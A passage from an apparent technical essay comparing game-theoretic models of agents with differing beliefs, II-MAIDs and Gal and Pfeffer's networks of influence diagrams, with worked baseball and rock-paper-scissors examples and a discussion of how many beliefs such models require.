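1. In her model, the mouse wants cheese and sees where it is, so its best policy is to approach.
2. With this policy in place, her own best decision is to put the cheese on the left, and she expects the mouse to follow.
3. In the true model, the mouse sees cheese on the left, dislikes it and goes right.

The person acts sensibly on her false belief and gets 0. The procedure must assume "open-mindedness", which means that each agent gives positive probability to some model for every situation it could meet. Otherwise an agent could have no beliefs from which to work out a response.

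Foxabbott and colleagues say that the solution is guaranteed to respect common knowledge of rationality. This is true only down to the bottom level, where some agents follow fixed policies that need not be rational. The mouse's expectations about the person make no difference here, because the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the prediction depends on what the fixed player does and how many levels the modeller includes. If the player at the bottom always plays rock, the one above plays paper, the next scissors and the next rock again.

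### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer had already let agents hold different models of one another. Their network of influence diagrams consists of several MAIDs, called blocks. Each block contains special chance nodes that give a particular agent's probabilities for which block the decision-maker is using to make a decision. Blocks can refer to each other in a circle, which represents endless reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think".

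One of their examples comes from baseball. Alice decides whether a runner should try to steal a base. Bob can order a pitch-out, a throw that makes the runner easier to catch but has a cost for Bob's team. Bob is certain that the runner is slow, but gives a probability of 0.8 to Alice believing that he is fast. The network has one block with a slow runner and one with a fast runner. By the published payoffs, a fast runner should always try to steal and a slow one never should, so Bob expects an attempt with probability 0.8. When Alice's team is ahead, his expected utilities are:

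| | Runner tries to steal (0.8) | Runner stays (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-out | 26 | −10 | 18.8 |
| No pitch-out | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

Bob should order the pitch-out, as he should when his own team is ahead. Gal and Pfeffer report that he does not, which contradicts the payoffs they give. Alice also knows that the runner is slow and keeps him where he is, so Bob's false belief about what she believes lowers his payoff by 10.

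Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop the assumption of a common prior over types, although Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as making it. The baseball example is incompatible with a common prior, because Bob thinks Alice is probably certain of something he is certain is false. The two formalisms do differ in that a modeller can convert a network of influence diagrams into a single ordinary MAID and solve it with existing algorithms, whereas an II-MAID has no single graph for the whole structure.

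The networks can also represent agents that don't act optimally given their own beliefs. Their equilibrium gives each decision two strategies: the best response to the agent's beliefs and the strategy the agent actually plays. An agent can also foresee its own mistakes. For example, a company's executives may know that once they have paid for an advertisement, they will be too optimistic about sales and produce too much. They can take this into account when deciding whether to advertise.

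Gal and Pfeffer argue that separate blocks are also clearer than types. A type in a Bayesian game combines what an agent wants, what it has observed and how it thinks the world works. If two types have different utility functions, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from preferences or from beliefs about a chance event that the modeller has averaged out. With separate blocks, the reader can see which table in the network differs.

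They tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and a player who does this breaks even on average against anyone. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent. Their program used the last four rounds to forecast the opponent's next move, then considered whether the opponent would follow the forecast, second-guess it or triple-guess it. If the forecast is rock, the opponent would play rock, scissors or paper respectively, so further levels of guessing would add no new moves. The program estimated how likely each possibility was from the opponent's play.

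The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten best programs from an international competition and won them all. However, the researchers had switched off one defence in the competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, to see whether their program could learn how it reasoned. That defence normally returned Iocaine Powder to equilibrium play when it was losing. The result supports modelling an opponent's beliefs, but doesn't show that the program would have beaten the original Iocaine Powder.

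### What the extra beliefs cost

An agent with private information needs beliefs about every other agent's information. In a fully written-out Bayesian game, each type of each agent has a joint distribution over the types of all the others. With five mice and three types each, a distribution over the other four mice has 3⁴ = 81 entries, 80 of them free because all 81 must add up to 1. The fifteen distributions therefore take 15 × 80 = 1,200 numbers. If the mice's tastes are independent and all agents share a prior, a diagram needs only two numbers per mouse, or ten in total.

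Gal and Pfeffer prove that any Bayesian game can be converted into a network of influence diagrams of proportional size, but the reverse conversion can make the model exponentially larger. To solve a network, one first converts it into a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) whose size is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. With four blocks of ten nodes and three agents, the MAID has at most 120 nodes. Even for a two-person baseball example with three blocks, Gal and Pfeffer call the resulting MAID complicated and hard to understand.

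Antos and Pfeffer note in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* that finding an equilibrium can require a lot of computation even with a common prior, and requires more without one.

The number of beliefs in a finite hierarchy can grow quickly with its depth. If each agent considers three models possible at every level, a four-level hierarchy that starts with one agent's beliefs can end in 3⁴ = 81 different models. An infinite hierarchy can be smaller if the same few models keep recurring, as in the AI evaluation. But a set of ten models with two agents needs twenty distributions over ten models, before the coherence condition restricts them. The modeller also has to specify the tables of all ten diagrams, including those that don't describe the actual game.
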